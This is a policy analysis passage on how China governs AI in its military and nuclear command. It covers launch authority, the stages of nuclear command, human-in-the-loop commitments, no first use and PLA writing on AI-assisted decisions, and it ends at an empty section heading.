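# How China governs AI in its military and nuclear command, and what outsiders can compare

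## Who commands China's nuclear weapons and what kinds of rules apply to military AI

Laws, military regulations, Communist Party directives and public pledges govern how China's armed forces may use artificial intelligence (AI), including in the systems that control the country's nuclear weapons. China is one of nine nuclear-armed states. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that it has about 620 warheads and believe its stockpile is growing faster than any other country's. The government holds that weapons systems must stay under human control. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and the then US president, Joe Biden, jointly declared that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists this among several such statements by nuclear-armed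 states.

Outsiders know much less about how that control works. China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. Saalman (2026) finds in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that China's official papers on nuclear forces have tended to give guiding principles and few operational specifics, so most of the detail comes from secondary sources inside and outside China.

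### Who can give the order

The Chinese Communist Party commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), through the Central Military Commission (CMC), a small body that Xi chairs. The CMC issues the PLA's regulations, sets its strategy and holds authority over nuclear weapons.

The Rocket Force is the PLA service that operates China's land-based missiles, both nuclear and conventional. It was founded in 1966 and was called the Second Artillery until 2016. The CMC has commanded it directly since 1967, according to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019), which draws heavily on PLA textbooks and histories. Regional theatre commands direct army, navy and air force operations. They can also direct conventional missile units, but nuclear missile units take orders only from the CMC. Outside the Rocket Force, the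 navy runs the missile submarines, and China has recently given some of its H-6 bombers a nuclear mission again.

According to Cunningham, leaders on both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, must approve any use of nuclear weapons or any increase in their alert level. Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders have delegated this power in advance to lower-ranking officers in case an attack kills the leadership. *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, is less definite. It reads a 2004 Chinese military text as suggesting that authority lies with the CMC, or perhaps with its chair alone, and adds that later reforms may have changed the procedure.

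Neither account cites a published law. Cunningham's source for the two-body requirement is a 2015 book on Party thinking about military reform, published by the PLA's Academy of Military Science press. The book is decent evidence of how PLA scholars described the arrangement, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

The difference between the two accounts also matters less now that the commission has shrunk. The Union of Concerned Scientists described a commission of 11 people, and it later had seven. On 28 August 2026 China removed Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli, which left two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The remaining members are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also helps to run the PLA's internal discipline body and joined the Politburo in October, as ABC News reported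 in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Cunningham describes no quorum or voting rule for a nuclear decision. With one general left beside Xi, requiring the CMC's consent adds little to requiring Xi's. If Cunningham is right about the Standing Committee's role, it would still have to agree, but Xi leads that committee too.

Other nuclear states assign launch authority differently. In the United States and France, the president alone can order a launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the nuclear codes, and it is unclear whether all three must take part. The outline of the US procedure after an order is public. According to Brookings' *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), the defense secretary or another official would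 generally verify that the order came from the president, and US Strategic Command would then pass it to launch teams, who make their own checks.

China has also relied on a physical check. Kristensen and colleagues think that nearly all its warheads are stored apart from their launchers, so someone has to release and move them before anyone can fire them. Some US officials have told the researchers that submarines on patrol carry warheads, but nobody has confirmed this. The researchers also think the military is unlikely to receive warheads in normal circumstances after Xi's purge of Rocket Force leaders.

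### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of an attack and carry nuclear orders. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, write that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and directing forces. This may overstate the difference, because a 2012 encyclopedia of China's missile force, which Cunningham quotes, counts intelligence gathering, warning systems and communications networks as parts of a strategic command system, along with the computers in command centres. Still, two governments that both promise to limit "AI in NC3" could have different equipment in mind, so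 it helps to name the function at issue.

Five stages lead from a suspected attack to a launch, and AI could enter at any of them:

1. Warning. Radars and satellites pick up signs of an attack. AI could watch the sensor feeds and flag anything that resembles a missile launch.
2. Assessment. Officers work out whether the signal is real, who fired and where the missiles will land. AI could compare a satellite alert with radar tracks and estimate the chance of a false alarm.
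3. Decision. Leaders choose whether to respond, and how. AI could draft a short list of options with the likely consequences of each.
4. Transmission. The order travels to the missile units, with proof that it is genuine. AI could reroute the message when jamming or damage cuts a link.
5. Launch. Crews check the order, prepare the missile and fire it. AI could recalculate the flight path to get around missile defences.

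Warning of a missile attack is a separate task from assessing whether the warning is true. In 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and reported an incoming American missile that did not exist. A human officer, Stanislav Petrov, assessed the report and judged it a false alarm.

All five examples are possibilities, not evidence of what China has built. *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (Kania 2019) considers how the PLA might use AI and other new technologies for warning, decision support, targeting and communications, and combines early indicators with choices the PLA may make later. Su and colleagues describe an increasingly capable Chinese network of warning radars and satellites, but add that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the early-warning systems that a faster launch posture would need.

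The word "automated" causes confusion because it has an older and more modest meaning in PLA writing. China's missile force began work on an "automated command system" after 1973. During a test launch in 1985, it tried out a Chinese-character microcomputer that relayed the commander's spoken instructions, and by about 1998 all its units had the network. Commanders far from the launch site can use it to watch preparations by live video, send orders, and call up maps, intelligence and weather data. Cunningham does not describe the computers making any decisions.

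### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

That network is a simple form of decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options and leaves the choice to a person. AI allows such software to interpret data as well as display it. The US Department of Defense, in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says the PLA's core operational concept calls for commanders to use big data and AI to process large amounts of information quickly so they can decide faster. The concept covers operations in general, and the department's account of it does not mention nuclear orders.

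An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A drone that loiters over a battlefield, finds a radar and dives on it without human approval is an autonomous weapon, while a program that marks which of forty radar contacts look like missiles for an air-defence officer is decision support. Most diplomacy on military AI has dealt with weapons like the drone, and its terms don't fit nuclear forces well because a ballistic missile normally flies to a target that planners chose beforehand. In the nuclear case, people fear that a machine might trigger a launch or supply false information that leads a leader to order one.

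Three phrases describe a person's role in a machine's actions. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves; the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself and the person can only step in to stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or can step in to stop it. An air-defence gun, for example, could wait for an operator to press a button, fire unless an operator cancels, or fire with no operator watching.

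The phrases are less exact than they sound. The Arms Control Association notes that states have not agreed on definitions and that the major nuclear powers are not holding active talks on how to put the principle into practice. Su and colleagues add that governments have not specified which actions a human must oversee. A promise about "the decision" to use nuclear weapons clearly covers the third stage, but it is unclear whether it also covers the warning and assessment that come before.

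Decision support by definition keeps a human in the loop, but that person may not be much of a check. People who work with a reliable system tend to stop questioning it, which is known as automation bias, and may come to mistake its suggestions for their own judgement. Time pressure makes this worse. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. It's hard to see how a person could independently check a machine's conclusion in that time, even if their approval were formally required.

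### Six kinds of rule

A Chinese rule barring software from launching nuclear missiles could take any of six forms. The form would determine who has to obey it and whether a foreigner could look it up.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that have consented to it | Nearly always |
| Customary international law: practice that states follow because they accept it as law | All states, except any that objected persistently while the rule was forming | There is no single text; lawyers infer the rule from what states do and declare |
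| Statute | The people and state bodies it covers | Usually |
| Military regulation | Members of the armed forces | Sometimes; armed forces keep many of them internal |
| Party document | Party members and organisations, including those inside the PLA | Sometimes in full, sometimes only in summary, sometimes not at all |
| Political commitment | Nobody in law, though a government that breaks one pays in reputation | Yes, since publicity is the purpose |

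International law has few rules specific to AI in nuclear command. China belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but that treaty covers disarmament and who may acquire nuclear weapons, and leaves each nuclear state to arrange its own chain of command. Customary law is hard to establish when states keep the relevant practice secret. General international law still applies, above all international humanitarian law, which limits the weapons and targets a state may choose in war.

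In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This wording is softer than a prohibition, so even a statute may do little more than announce a policy. The Arms Control Association's factsheet lists two items for China, both political commitments: the 2024 affirmation with Biden and a passage in a November 2025 white paper. The factsheet doesn't prove that China lacks a binding rule, because foreign researchers would probably not have seen one if the CMC had issued it as an internal regulation.

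China's rules on nuclear command can stay out of public view for decades. The CMC took direct command of the missile force in 1967, but Cunningham's source for the regulations that established this is a history published in Beijing in 2016. The CMC sets out the PLA's current strategy in "military strategic guidelines", which cover the general principles for using force and the conflicts the PLA should prepare for. The US Department of Defense notes that these guidelines are not public, and can say only that the CMC last updated them in 2019 and probably began another revision in late 2022.

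The Party publishes its documents inconsistently. When its leadership adopted a resolution on discipline and self-governance in October 2026, Xinhua, the state news agency, released a summary on the day the meeting closed. Such a summary conveys the political direction but is a poor basis for legal comparison, where the answer can depend on a single verb.

The table excludes PLA textbooks, although much of what foreigners know about Chinese nuclear command comes from them. A textbook may reflect regulations that the reader cannot see, but the textbook itself is not legally binding. Cunningham, who used these books extensively, wrote only one sentence about the law governing the system: "The legal framework for China's NC3 system is unknown."

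Analysts have drawn three conclusions from this material. Some expect humans to stay in charge whatever the technology offers, because China's nuclear tradition combines tight leadership control with a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Others answer that China's pledges are worded so loosely that it could automate nearly everything short of the final order. A third view, close to Saalman's, is that nobody can settle that dispute from what China has published, and that researchers would learn more by comparing what its AI-enabled systems do.

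## The case that China's nuclear tradition keeps humans in charge

The case for expecting people to keep control of China's nuclear weapons begins with a promise from 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) announced the country's first atomic bomb test, held on 16 October that year, and promised that China would not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". The argument is that a country that means this has little use for a machine that launches missiles by itself, and that leaders who guard the order to fire as closely as China's do have good reason not to want one.

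### No first use, a small arsenal and the ability to hit back

China had faced nuclear threats before it made this promise, which analysts call no first use. *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security* (Niu, 2025) traces the decision to build the bomb largely to the Korean War. President Truman said in November 1950 that the United States had considered using nuclear weapons against Chinese soldiers, and the Eisenhower administration threatened in May 1953 to use them to end the war. Mao Zedong also distrusted a proposed Soviet nuclear umbrella. In January 1955, China decided to develop its own nuclear industry.

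In the 1964 statement, the government called the atom bomb a "paper tiger" and insisted that people, not weapons, decide wars. It said it aimed to break the nuclear powers' monopoly and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It also proposed a world summit where the nuclear powers would first agree not to use the weapons against each other or against countries without them. On this account, the only purpose of China's bomb is to stop other countries from using theirs or threatening to.

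China's no-first-use pledge is unusually broad. India also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but Saalman notes that India keeps the option of using them in response to a major biological or chemical attack. China makes no such exception, and it also promises unconditionally never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none.

Chinese governments have repeated the pledge through large changes in the country's position. When Russia abandoned the Soviet Union's no-first-use policy in 1993, China responded the next year by proposing a no-first-use treaty to the other nuclear powers. It also signed a joint statement with Russia in which they promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. The nuclear passages of the 2019 defence white paper largely repeated those of 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White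 Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* (2019). A national security white paper repeated the pledge in May 2025. That November, the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) repeated it in almost the same words as in 1964.

China's no-first-use policy goes with assured retaliation and minimum deterrence. Assured retaliation is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back hard enough to deter one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes this as China's goal for decades, and says many Chinese experts believe that mutual vulnerability with the United States makes both an arms race and nuclear use in a crisis less likely. Minimum deterrence means keeping an arsenal no larger than assured retaliation requires. Both 2025 white papers commit China to the "minimum level" that its security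 requires.

The number of warheads that counts as a "minimum" is not fixed, because it depends on what an opponent can do. In an example with invented numbers, China wants 20 warheads to reach their targets after an attack. If one warhead in five would survive the attack and half of the survivors would get past missile defences, China needs 200. If the attacker gets better at finding launchers, so that only one in ten survives, China needs 400 to achieve the same aim.

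This is roughly how Chinese writers explain the recent growth of the arsenal. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, puts it at around 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. The explanation is coherent, but it could justify an arsenal of almost any size. Niu recalls that in the early 2000s some Chinese scholars argued for extreme self-restraint, even as the United States built missile defences, while others disagreed. By about 2020 only the arguments for more weapons were still being heard. China's promise about when it would use nuclear weapons has therefore lasted much better than its restraint on the size of the arsenal.

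### Why a state that only retaliates can afford to wait

Chinese officials and scholars have supplied the pieces of the argument about automation. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. China will use nuclear weapons only after another state has used them.
2. If enough of its weapons can survive an attack, China can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened.
3. The main thing automatic launch offers is speed, so China gains less from it than a state that plans to fire first, or to fire before enemy missiles land.
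4. China's leaders keep the authority to launch for themselves, and worry a great deal about a launch they did not order.
5. A program that could launch on its own would take that authority away from them, as giving it in advance to a general would. They therefore have reason to refuse both.

The argument depends mostly on leaders being able to wait before they retaliate. Suppose radars report a hundred missiles flying towards China. A government that plans to fire before they land has perhaps half an hour to work out whether the report is true, but one confident that some of its own missiles will survive can let the half hour pass. If the report was false, the error does no harm. If it was true, the leaders can still retaliate that evening or the next day. Waiting tests the warning better than any software could, and it doesn't require leaders to trust the software.

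Official statements about command support the later steps. In the November 2025 white paper, the government describes control of nuclear forces as "highly centralized" and says units strictly follow the CMC's orders. It also says strict laws and "reliable technical means" prevent an unauthorised or accidental launch. Niu cites a similar judgement by the Tsinghua scholar Wu Riqiang, that China built its nuclear command system more to prevent mistaken launches than to guarantee that a launch would go ahead. Consistent with this, Cunningham found no evidence that leaders have delegated launch authority in advance.

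Chinese thinking about nuclear weapons also supports the case for human control. Zhu Guangya, one of the founders of the nuclear programme, held that tactical and strategic nuclear weapons differ little in their effects. Niu reports that most top leaders and nuclear scientists are believed to share this view, and that Chinese academics have done little research on battlefield nuclear use. Armed forces that planned to fire nuclear weapons during a tank battle would want decisions within minutes, but China has shown much less interest in that kind of war than the United States has.

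Chinese specialists who write about AI mostly reach the conclusion that the argument predicts. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) collects and translates Chinese-language writing on the subject. Su and Yuan found an apparent general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should play only an auxiliary part in strategic command, and that humans should make the final decision however far the technology advances. This is decent evidence of what Chinese specialists think is right, but it is unofficial, and Su and Yuan carefully separate it from government policy.

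### What Chinese experts expect AI to do to nuclear stability

Chinese experts agree much less about whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. In August 2018, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng wrote an early and influential report on the question for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In the report, later listed in English as Tsinghua CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020), they argued both sides, according to Saalman's summary.

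Chen and Zhu also saw potential benefits from AI. They pointed out that nuclear-armed states often distrust each other and have to guess at each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information. For example, if AI analysis of satellite images showed that a rival's missile units were only on exercise, leaders would be less likely to mistake their movements for an attack. AI could also help inspectors check that a country was keeping a disarmament agreement. Where AI did cause instability, states could respond with technical measures, such as hardening their missile silos so that more would survive.

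China and Russia put some of their missiles on trucks because moving launchers are hard to track and so more likely to survive an attack. Chen and Zhu wrote that AI-assisted reconnaissance had increased both countries' fear of American technology for following these launchers. AI could do damage without exposing every launcher, since weakening a country's confidence that it could retaliate is enough. Its leaders might then feel pressure to strike first, or might build more dangerous weapons to compensate, and the resulting race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI systems. A threatened state could attack the enemy's sensors, fool its image-recognition software or use decoys, but Chen and Zhu recognised that these defences could themselves cause misjudgement and accidental escalation.

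This second half of their report complicates the argument from restraint, because it describes how a state that wants only to retaliate could end up deploying AI it does not trust.

Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University was more hopeful in a 2022 article. He argued that AI could make arms control agreements more binding by improving the review of arsenals, and could reduce misjudgement by making early warning more reliable. He also listed nuclear command networks and autonomous nuclear delivery platforms among the systems AI could improve. "Autonomous" may refer there to steering rather than to the decision to fire, but if he had regarded machine control as obviously out of bounds, he would probably have said so. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites Zhang and an American scholar for the warning that neither side in a crisis can easily predict what the other's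 AI systems will recommend or do, because these systems are "black boxes".

Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, argued in 2025 that if nobody can see how an AI-enabled nuclear control system reaches its conclusions, leaders will doubt it in an emergency, just when they need it. In an April 2025 article for the news site The Paper, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies identified several ways in which putting AI into NC3 would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. Other Chinese writers whose work the foundation reviews fear that an enemy could feed false data to a warning system, or that a model would perform badly because there have been so few real nuclear crises for it to learn from.

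Several of the writers whom Su and Yuan translated think the subject is overblown, at least for now. They maintain that AI matters mainly for conventional war and will not change the ability of American, Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons to survive an attack and get through defences. Drones with conventional explosives can do little damage to a reinforced silo, they argue, and searching an ocean for submarines would take an enormous number of underwater drones. If they are right, China can keep waiting for some time.

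In Su and Yuan's collection, a Chinese author considers launchers with more autonomy and judges them technically achievable. The author lists reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's trust in the system as obstacles, but does not list no first use. Engineers can improve reliability, and trust may follow, so these are weaker barriers than a principle would be.

None of this is a reliable guide to PLA plans. Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on the subject draws heavily on Western writing and American systems, and Su and Yuan show that two PLA analysts closely followed an article by a Western scholar. Chinese and Western experts probably agree in part because they have read the same papers.

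### Does no first use really limit automation?

China's no-first-use pledge does not ensure that humans stay in charge, because it restricts when China may use nuclear weapons, not who or what makes the decision. A computer that fired China's missiles once sensors had confirmed three nuclear explosions on Chinese soil would comply with the pledge, provided the sensors were right, even though no human made the decision. The obstacles to such a machine are the leaders' unwillingness to give up control and the separate promise that Xi made with Biden in 2024.

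The pledge does even less to limit AI in early warning. A government can honour it while AI reads the radar data, judges whether the attack is real and drafts the response for a leader to approve. The Jamestown Foundation makes the same point about the 2024 promise, since AI can be added to NC3 in many ways that still keep people in the process. Centralised command may make such tools more attractive, because a few leaders would have to absorb a lot of information quickly. It would also leave them heavily dependent on the information that reached them.

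Waiting is safe only for a country whose weapons would survive an attack. Brookings' *Chinese Perspectives on Strategic Stability Engagement with the United States* describes American efforts to detect Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and to watch mobile missiles from space. Yuan reports Chinese concern that AI will considerably improve this surveillance and American missile defences. If leaders came to believe that most of their missiles would be gone within the hour, they could no longer let half an hour pass before deciding. They would want the faster warning and decisions that AI offers.

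If only the top leadership can order a launch, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their communications could prevent retaliation even if the missiles survive. Niu describes one traditional solution, authorising regional commanders in advance, and the danger that they would then act on bad information. Software that could send the order by itself would solve the same problem and create a similar danger. Leaders who want tight control therefore have reason to distrust automated launch in peacetime, but they might want it if they expected to be attacked. China could meet much of the need by less drastic means, such as AI that reroutes messages around damaged links, and this seems more likely.

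Some Chinese advice already favours more military AI. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that Washington has let AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons, which they warn could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes. They recommend that China greatly improve its own AI-based fighting ability while promoting global rules and cooperation with the United States. They do not propose automating the decision to launch, but their fear of American AI leads them to recommend more Chinese AI, the opposite of what the argument from restraint would suggest. Jiang (2026) has since urged in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nuclear dialogues explicitly cover emerging technologies.

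Niu reports the optimists' reply from a meeting of Chinese and American experts in Shanghai in March 2024. The Chinese participants believed that only a country with a very small arsenal needs to launch on warning, meaning before the incoming missiles land. China now has more weapons, so on this view its leaders can be sure of retaliating after an attack and will not rush to launch. The expansion that alarms Washington would therefore make a mistaken launch less likely. Rust (2025), a sympathetic outside reader, argues along these lines in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*. He interprets the build-up as strengthening a defensive posture, and suggests that a more confident China may be more open to voluntary measures to reduce nuclear risks.

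Having more survivable weapons does make waiting safer. But the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals than China, and both have kept the option of launching on warning, so a large arsenal doesn't remove the temptation. Wu wrote in September 2025 that China's nuclear establishment still worried about the future survival of its arsenal, despite the recent improvements. In the November white paper, the government lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the abilities it is improving, which a state planning to wait would not ordinarily emphasize. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) judges that this wording does not confirm American claims that China is preparing to launch on warning.

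The tradition is therefore fairly good evidence that China won't let a machine launch its missiles on its own, but it is poor evidence of how much AI will shape the warnings people rely on when deciding whether to launch.

### Would the pledge hold in a crisis?

This argument assumes that China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, even under pressure, which many people outside China doubt. The hardest case involves conventional weapons. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American force trying to destroy the conventional missiles might hit nuclear ones too. Niu describes how Chinese leaders could read this as a deliberate attempt to disarm them and feel that they had to use their remaining weapons or lose them. Since no nuclear weapon would yet have gone off, firing one in response would be first use, which the wording of China's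 1964 pledge forbids without exception. It is uncertain whether leaders would keep the pledge while losing their deterrent. AI would make this case harder if swarms of conventionally armed drones could hunt for nuclear launchers, as some Chinese writers fear.

The growth of the arsenal raises other doubts. The pledge barely restricted China when its force was small and could do little except retaliate, but a larger and more accurate force gives it more choices. Niu acknowledges that the expansion has led the United States to reassess whether China might have an incentive to strike first, and Asia Times describes how the pledge fits with the growing force as increasingly central to understanding the 2025 white paper. The Toda Peace Institute's *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* accepts that such pledges are often seen as stabilising, but finds that the government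 avoided the concerns that dominate current arms control debates.

In its November white paper, the Chinese government points to its record. It claims to have the "most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" of any nuclear-weapon state, and says it has never threatened another country with nuclear weapons, stationed them abroad or extended a nuclear umbrella to an ally. It responds to complaints about secrecy by saying that openness about intentions and policies is the kind that matters most at present, and that no first use is the most practical form of transparency. Wu explains the preference for secrecy as the habit of a weaker power. In Wu's account, China came to see arms control as a tool the superpowers used to hold it back, and it prioritized building a force that could retaliate over reassuring others.

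Niu adds a more useful argument, that China would look especially bad if it broke its no-first-use promise because it has campaigned for the rule for decades. It has pressed the other nuclear powers for a treaty or political statement on mutual no first use, and has vocally opposed nuclear threats over the war in Ukraine.

Sixty years of consistency is evidence of what China says and how it behaves in ordinary times, but weaker evidence of what it would do in a war. According to Wu, the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear weapons during the 1969 border crisis and China kept its no-first-use pledge, but it then had so few weapons that using them first would have made little military sense. No country has attacked China's nuclear forces. The prospect of damage to China's reputation would probably deter a Chinese leader from making nuclear threats in a quarrel over trade or fishing grounds,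 but it would matter much less to a leader who believed the country was about to lose its last chance to retaliate.

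## The case that China's commitments leave wide room for automation

Sceptics can accept the argument from China's nuclear tradition and still worry, because human control over the launch order leaves China free to let machines find targets, judge threats and plan attacks. PLA leaders and theorists have written for years that they want something close to that.

### From mechanization to intelligentization

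*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Chinese defence writing divides military modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization comes first, followed by informatization, which uses information technology to improve command, precision strikes and operations in space and cyberspace, and then intelligentization, the military use of AI and other advanced technologies. For example, a mechanized artillery unit has guns mounted on vehicles. An informatized unit also receives target coordinates from a drone over a network. In an intelligentized unit, software finds the target in the drone's video and recommends which gun should fire.

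The PLA started new phases of modernization before finishing earlier ones. In a 2017 speech, Xi told it to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and urged it to speed up intelligentization. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes how the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a leading PLA textbook, then made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict.

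The main dates for China's military modernization are 2027, the PLA's centenary, and 2035, when the Party aims to have "basically" completed it. The most ambitious goal, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), is to match or overtake the US military by mid-century. These targets cover the armed forces as a whole, so whether China meets them would be weak evidence of how much authority it had given to machines.

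Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026. He called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the PLA's information networks, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The Star's *Xi urges military to step up use of unmanned, AI technologies* (2026) led with this instruction, but it takes up only one sentence in Xinhua's Chinese-language report, which gives more space to Party loyalty, corruption and cooperation between the military and civilian authorities. Still, Xi chairs the CMC, so even a short instruction from him carries weight. Within days, China unveiled an AI system for planning mass air strikes, according to Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), though the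 PLA must have begun work on it long before Xi spoke.

Xi does not mention human control in either Xinhua account. A sceptic might conclude that China talks about human control to foreigners and about speed and combat power to its own officials.

### What PLA theorists want from AI in command

On 24 November 2026, PLA Daily, the CMC's newspaper, published an unusually clear account of the ambition, *Understanding the Transformation of Cognition in Intelligentized War* by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026). Armies have traditionally passed information up to a commander, who judged it from experience. Zhang and Meng argue that this judgement gets worse once there is more information than one person can absorb. They want to leave quantity to algorithms, which would compare radio, network and other data within seconds or milliseconds, and might even pick out an enemy commander's habits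 from intercepted communications. Humans would handle quality and be free to concentrate on strategy, values and creative thinking.

The uses described so far support decisions and keep a person in charge. Zhang and Meng also want software to rate the reliability of incoming information, discard what it classifies as noise, and give the commander ranked results instead of the raw data. The software would then list possible plans with each one's estimated chance of success and drawbacks. The commander would choose a plan that was good enough in the time available instead of looking for the best one.

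Suppose sensors report 300 objects near a disputed island. The software discards 260 as fishing boats, clutter or duplicates and ranks the other 40 by threat. It then offers three plans of attack, and the commander has one minute to choose. If one of the discarded objects was a hospital ship that made all three plans unlawful, the commander would have no way of knowing. China would still have kept its commitments, because a human made the decision.

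Zhang and Meng also describe soldiers, drones, reconnaissance posts and command centres as "nodes" that can observe, assess threats and share their conclusions without waiting for instructions. If an enemy destroyed a command post, the other nodes would carry on. The article does not expressly extend this freedom to firing, but a military would be tempted to do so for a drone that has found a target and lost contact with its commander.

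Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science*, the country's leading defence journal, that algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. Bloomberg reported this in August 2026, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA carried its story in *China's Military Confirms the Leading Role of AI in Future Wars* (2026). Zhu argued that the PLA should work with machines to stay ahead of an opponent in battlefield awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. In the same issue, researchers from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology more modestly proposed improving joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

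Zhu's phrase about "automating decisions" is the more alarming of the two, but it comes from a news summary of a Chinese text and could mean anything from rerouting supplies to choosing targets. Zhu, a general who heads an engineering university, does not set the PLA's rules for either.

But others share Zhu's view. In 2024, the South China Morning Post reported on PLA researchers who wrote that AI could in some cases make complex tactical decisions independently. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, found in Chinese writing about air warfare that strategists expect intelligent drones to change the rules of air combat by speeding up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It says these strategists hope to dominate opposing commanders psychologically by making better decisions faster.

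The sceptics' argument rests mainly on speed. If the side that decides first wins, each side has a reason to shorten every pause in which a person checks the machine. Those pauses could shrink gradually, through software updates and exercises, without anyone in Beijing deciding to abandon human control.

### Wortzel's argument: one rule for nuclear weapons, another below them

Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who served twice as a military attaché in China, connects these writings to China's nuclear promise in *Artificial Intelligence and its Influence in Chinese Military Thought and Operations* (*Defense Dossier*, 31 December 2024). He argues that China signals restraint at the nuclear level while pushing hard below it for autonomous systems and AI-enabled "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. He reports that about a third of the articles in one 2024 issue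 of *China Military Science* explored AI-controlled kill chains and how American forces use AI.

Wortzel considers Xi and Biden's November 2024 statement hollow for two reasons. It leaves open what AI may do in conventional war, and decisions on strategic strikes already depend heavily on AI-sorted data to identify targets. The first point is largely right. Apart from the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two leaders only stressed developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which rules out very little. Wortzel cites no evidence for the second point and does not specify whether it describes Chinese practice, American practice or both.

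A promise about nuclear weapons does not contradict the use of AI to aim conventional ones. Wortzel nevertheless calls the two approaches contradictory, and The Washington Times (2025) went further, reporting that Chinese military writings contradict Xi's promises and reveal plans for "unrestrained robot weapons". The sceptics' case is stronger without the accusation of bad faith, because they then need no evidence of what Xi privately intended.

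Wortzel's more original point is that an adversary in a crisis may misread China's actions because it may not know which Chinese systems wait for a human decision. For example, AI-enabled planning software might detect an approaching American fleet and recommend dispersing a unit of DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A local commander might approve within a minute. American satellites would see launchers leaving their base, and Washington would have to work out whether the missiles were nuclear and whether the movement reflected a decision by Xi or a routine response to a software alert. If it wrongly assumed that Xi had ordered the movement, it might prepare for a nuclear attack that nobody in Beijing was considering. Conversely, it might dismiss a deliberate warning as an automated response.

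Nouwens reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. Nouwens expects the risk of escalation to grow if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, because outsiders will not understand how the PLA makes decisions or what data it uses. This risk would exist even if China kept its commitments, and a stricter nuclear pledge would not remove it.

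Even specialists confuse the two levels. In the same issue of *Defense Dossier*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo wrote that Biden and Xi had agreed to bar the use of AI for nuclear command and control, but their statement mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If China put AI in a warning radar, an American official who shared Triolo's understanding would think it had broken its word, while a Chinese official would see no violation.

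### Legal warfare and the question of sincerity

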